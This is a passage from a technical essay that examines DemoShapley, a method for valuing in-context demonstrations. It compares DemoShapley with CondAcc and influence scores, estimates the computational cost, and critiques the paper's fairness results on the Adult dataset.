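where n is the size of the pool, B is the beta function, and α and β are numbers that the user sets. If both are 1, every weight is 1 and the method is ordinary DemoShapley. If α is 2 and β is 1, the formula simplifies to 2(n − j + 1)/(n + 1). With a pool of 100, the first demonstration then has a weight of 1.98 and the sixteenth a weight of 1.68. The difference is small because the formula spreads the decline over all 100 positions, and the prompt uses only the first 16. A larger α gives a steeper decline, but the paper doesn't report which values the researchers used.

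Sampling stops after a maximum number of rounds, or earlier if the Gelman–Rubin statistic falls to 1.005. This statistic compares the variation between separate sequences of estimates with the variation within each, and it approaches 1 as the sequences come to agree. A value near 1 means that more sampling would change the estimates little, though another development set could still give different values.

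### CondAcc and the influence score

Xie and colleagues compared their method with two older scores that use prompts of a fixed length. Chang and Jia (2022), in *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning*, introduced CondAcc, which is the average accuracy of all the sampled prompts that contain a given demonstration. Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, subtract the average accuracy of the prompts that don't contain it:

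influence(i) = average accuracy with i − average accuracy without i

If prompts average 74% accuracy with a demonstration and 71% without it, the demonstration's CondAcc score is 74% and its influence is 3 points. As Nguyen and Wong note, the two scores rank demonstrations identically. When every demonstration appears equally often, a higher average accuracy with one implies a lower average accuracy without it.

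Such scores can improve accuracy. Across five tasks and two models, prompts drawn from the 20 demonstrations with the highest CondAcc scores were 7.7 points more accurate on average than prompts drawn from the whole pool. Chang and Jia chose equal numbers of high-scoring demonstrations from each class so that the selection wouldn't contain only one answer, but they didn't balance social groups.

### The number of model calls

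DemoShapley must run every prompt on the whole development set. Suppose the pool and the development set contain 100 examples each, prompts have up to 16 demonstrations, and each demonstration is to be measured 100 times. That takes 625 random orders. Each order requires 16 prompts, and each prompt requires 100 predictions, for a total of 1 million model calls.

CondAcc and the influence score would need only 62,500 calls for the same number of appearances, because each prompt gives information about all 16 of its demonstrations. DemoShapley's measurements may be more precise, because the rest of the prompt stays the same when a demonstration is added. JUDGE's direct search takes about 50,000 calls to choose five demonstrations from a pool of the same size.

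Even a hundred measurements per demonstration may be too few to tell demonstrations of ordinary quality apart. If 16 demonstrations together raise accuracy by 8 points, the average change per demonstration is half a point. If single changes typically vary by 4 points in either direction, the average of 100 of them has a standard error of 0.4 points, which is almost as large as the average change itself.

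Chang and Jia used about 50,000 prompts for each model and task, and found in preliminary tests that they needed at least 10,000. Their most demanding case, a model with 13 billion weights, took more than 500 hours on one graphics processor. A new model may also require new scores. The correlation between CondAcc scores for GPT-J and OPT-13B ranged from −0.03 to 0.46 across the five tasks. Nguyen and Wong also found that the best and worst demonstrations were rarely the same across seven models.

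### Accuracy on Adult

Before testing fairness, Xie and colleagues checked whether the values predict accuracy. They added the highest-valued demonstrations to a prompt, and in a separate test the lowest-valued ones. These are the accuracies on Adult for two open models:

| Method | Llama 3 8B: highest | Lowest | Mistral 7B: highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DemoShapley | 79.7% | 47.5% | 73.5% | 49.7% |
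| Beta-DemoShapley | 80.1% | 45.3% | 73.7% | 49.5% |
| CondAcc | 74.5% | 58.7% | 74.7% | 51.2% |
| Influence | 74.7% | 52.0% | 71.3% | 52.2% |
| Leave-one-out | 73.7% | 57.6% | 67.1% | 57.0% |

All the methods separate helpful demonstrations from harmful ones. DemoShapley has a clear lead with Llama but not with Mistral, where CondAcc's best demonstrations gave the highest accuracy.

The CondAcc and influence rows also roughly indicate the noise. The two scores should select almost the same demonstrations, yet Llama's accuracy with the lowest-valued ones differs by 6.7 points between them. That difference is larger than DemoShapley's 5.2-point lead over CondAcc with the highest-valued demonstrations.

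In another test, the researchers changed the labels of 10 of the 100 examples in a pool from Adult. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the 20 examples with the lowest DemoShapley values included five of the relabeled examples, and the 20 with the lowest CondAcc values included six, compared with an expected two if the examples were ranked at random.

### The fairness test

Xie and colleagues borrowed the design of their fairness test from *DecodingTrust*, using a balanced test set and demonstrations with a base rate parity of 0, 0.5 or 1. The table gives the demographic parity difference and then the equalized odds difference for prompts with 16 demonstrations. Accuracy was between 72% and 75% in every case.

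| Method | Parity 0 | Parity 0.5 | Parity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DemoShapley | 0.029 / 0.016 | 0.112 / 0.136 | 0.146 / 0.164 |
| Beta-DemoShapley | 0.027 / 0.025 | 0.123 / 0.136 | 0.110 / 0.155 |
| CondAcc | 0.059 / 0.056 | 0.114 / 0.148 | 0.168 / 0.196 |
| Influence | 0.068 / 0.036 | 0.120 / 0.148 | 0.172 / 0.192 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.136 / 0.183 | 0.158 / 0.188 | 0.156 / 0.160 |

The researchers overstate their results when they conclude that both versions of their method "consistently" select less biased demonstrations. With balanced demonstrations, both versions have the smallest gaps, and leave-one-out has by far the largest. But at a parity of 0.5, DemoShapley's lead over CondAcc shrinks to 0.002 on one measure and 0.012 on the other, and Beta-DemoShapley has a larger demographic parity difference than CondAcc. At a parity of 1, leave-one-out has a slightly smaller equalized odds difference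 than DemoShapley.

The 16-demonstration results include no randomly chosen demonstrations, although the researchers used a random baseline when they tested accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. Without one, the table can only show that DemoShapley did better than other ways of valuing demonstrations, and these might themselves be worse than chance. The nearest substitute comes from *DecodingTrust*, which gave GPT-3.5 prompts of 32 demonstrations without valuing them:

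| 32 demonstrations | Parity 0 | Parity 0.5 | Parity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DemoShapley | 0.076 / 0.144 | 0.094 / 0.124 | 0.122 / 0.132 |
| Beta-DemoShapley | 0.083 / 0.165 | 0.084 / 0.114 | 0.147 / 0.204 |
| *DecodingTrust*, no valuation | 0.033 / 0.057 | 0.026 / 0.062 | 0.12 / 0.20 |

At parities of 0 and 0.5, the demonstrations in *DecodingTrust*, which had not been valued, produced smaller gaps than either version of DemoShapley. The comparison is loose, because the test sets differed and the versions of GPT-3.5 may have too. The model was also less accurate in *DecodingTrust* (61.5% with balanced demonstrations) than with DemoShapley (72.8%), and a weak classifier can have small gaps. Still, these results provide no evidence that valuation made GPT-3.5 fairer.

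DemoShapley's results also changed a great deal with prompt length. Going from 16 to 32 balanced demonstrations raised its equalized odds difference from 0.016 to 0.144, possibly in part because DemoShapley had assigned lower values to the additional demonstrations. But with 32 demonstrations, the equalized odds difference was larger for balanced prompts than for fully skewed ones. This reversal of the usual pattern looks more like noise.

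### An impossible pair of numbers

The smallest gaps in the 16-demonstration table can't be right as described. If a share p of each group is truly positive, the group's selection rate is

SR = p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR

If the same share of women and men in a test set have positive labels, the gap in their selection rates, called the demographic parity difference, is a weighted average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. It therefore can't exceed the larger of those two gaps, which is the equalized odds difference. But DemoShapley has a demographic parity difference of 0.029 and an equalized odds difference of 0.016. With balanced demonstrations, the demographic parity difference exceeds the equalized odds difference for four of the five methods, all except leave-one-out.

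Perhaps the test set wasn't exactly balanced, or the researchers averaged repeated runs differently for the two measures. For imbalance alone to explain the figures for the influence score, the share of high earners would have to differ between women and men by about 0.07, which is fairly large. Whatever the cause, the error affects the figures that most strongly support the fairness claim.

The differences are also hard to interpret because the paper gives neither error bars nor the size of the test set. If the test set had 500 women and 500 men, a demographic parity difference would have a margin of error of about 0.06 either way, twice DemoShapley's lead of 0.030 over CondAcc. Comparing prompts on the same people reduces this problem. But with balanced demonstrations, DemoShapley's lead over influence in equalized odds is 0.020, the same as the gap between CondAcc and influence, two methods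 that should choose nearly the same examples.

### Why accuracy might or might not favour fairness

The calculation of the values does not take sex into account. Suppose a development set contains 100 women and 100 men, with 50 high earners in each group, and the model correctly identifies 25 of the high-earning women and 35 of the high-earning men. Adding one demonstration raises the count for men by six, and adding another instead raises the count for women by six. Each raises accuracy by 3 points, so they get the same value. However, the first widens the gap in recall from 0.20 to 0.32, while the second narrows it to 0.08.

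Xie and colleagues could reply that improving accuracy often improves fairness too when base rates are equal. On a balanced development set, using sex to guess income doesn't make a model more accurate on average, so demonstrations that direct the model to better evidence, such as occupation, receive higher values. This is plausible, and the FairShap experiment on faces showed something similar, when values for accuracy narrowed the gap because the reference set was balanced. But then much of the benefit comes from the balanced development set, and a user who took a random sample of Adult instead would lose it. In such a sample, relying on sex would improve accuracy, and demonstrations that help only women would count for less because there are fewer women. The paper doesn't report how many women and high earners its development set contained.

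Another objection is that the researchers fixed the base rate parity of each prompt, so the values could only determine which people filled the places. This makes the comparison between methods cleaner, but someone who simply takes the 16 highest-valued demonstrations might get a prompt with any parity. Parity had a larger effect than the choice of method in this test. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 increased DemoShapley's demographic parity difference by 0.083, while replacing DemoShapley with CondAcc at a parity of 0 increased it by 0.030. If high-value demonstrations tend to be high-earning men and low-earning women, selecting by value could widen the gap, and the published test would not detect it.

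The numbers of women and of high earners can also vary when the parity is fixed. Hu and colleagues, including Mengnan Du, who also worked on DemoShapley, had argued that the share of minority examples affects fairness, but the DemoShapley results don't include that share. One method could therefore have had an advantage simply because it chose more women.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have published a replication of the fairness test, on GPT-3.5-turbo or on a newer model. Research on valuing demonstrations has continued, but mostly for purposes other than fairness. *Valuing Training Data via Causal Inference for In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates each demonstration's average marginal effect, to make performance depend less on which demonstrations are randomly drawn. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) cites DemoShapley and applies Shapley values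 to the skills of AI agents.

*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reduces the computation. It links each record in a dataset to its k most similar neighbours, then measures how much each neighbour, as the only demonstration, changes the probability of the record's correct answer. With 100 records and ten neighbours each, this takes about 1,100 evaluations instead of a million. However, an example's effect on its own may differ from its effect in a longer prompt. In Chang and Jia's experiments with GPT-J, demonstrations chosen by their accuracy when used alone gave an average accuracy of 67.0%, compared with 72.4% for CondAcc and 65.2% for the whole pool.

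The most careful recent test comes from robotics. *Similar Is Not Useful* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that controls a simulated robot arm and takes recorded demonstrations as context. For each task, the researchers drew 60 random sets of five from 20 demonstrations, made ten attempts with each set, and used regression to estimate how much each demonstration contributed to success. They then tested the robot from starting positions they hadn't used for these estimates. Over 19 tasks, it succeeded in 66.4% of attempts with the five highest-valued demonstrations, 55.5% with random ones and 43.8% with the lowest-valued ones.

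So valuation can find useful demonstrations, and the gain can hold on new cases. But the individual values were very unreliable. When the researchers calculated them separately from each half of the starting positions, the average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.14. Trying ten random sets and keeping the best gave about two-thirds of the gain over choosing by similarity, with a sixth of the attempts. Li and colleagues also list six early findings that they withdrew after repeating measurements. One, based on a single draw, was that this random search didn't work. DemoShapley's fairness results could be just as fragile.

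### A test with a fairness utility

DemoShapley could easily value demonstrations for fairness. Nguyen and Wong point out that their influence score works with any measure of performance, and the same is true of DemoShapley. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) already uses selection rates and true positive rates as utilities, though it divides them among whole groups, such as women and men, rather than single examples. For demonstrations, one possible utility is

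U = α · accuracy − (1 − α) · (equalized odds difference)

where α here sets the weight of accuracy. In the example with 50 high earners of each sex, let α be 0.5 and assume that the gap in recall is the larger of the two gaps throughout. The demonstration that helps the men then changes U by −0.045, and the one that helps the women changes it by +0.075. Accuracy alone gave them equal values. Unlike an untrained classifier, a language model with no demonstrations already makes meaningful predictions, so these values would show whether a demonstration improves on zero-shot prompting.

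Combining demonstrations with high individual values wouldn't necessarily produce a fair prompt. If each of 16 demonstrations makes the model slightly more likely to select women, together they could replace a gap in men's favour with one in women's favour. On Adult, Halim and colleagues had already found JUDGE's step-by-step search much fairer than picking the demonstrations that scored best individually. A good experiment would therefore compare DemoShapley with JUDGE, with a version of DemoShapley that uses accuracy alone, and with many random prompts containing the same numbers of women, men and high earners. It would also run each method without fixing those numbers, to see which mix the values lead to.

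The results would need to cover several models and several draws, and to give true and false positive rates for each sex on people not used in the valuation. The development set would also have to be larger. In a set of 200 people with 50 high-earning women, one changed answer about such a woman moves overall accuracy by half a point but the true positive rate for women by 2 points. With a development set of 200 people, about the size that JUDGE's jury needed, and a pool of 100 demonstrations, measuring each demonstration 100 times would take 2 million model calls. JUDGE would need about a twentieth as many to choose five demonstrations with a jury of the same size.
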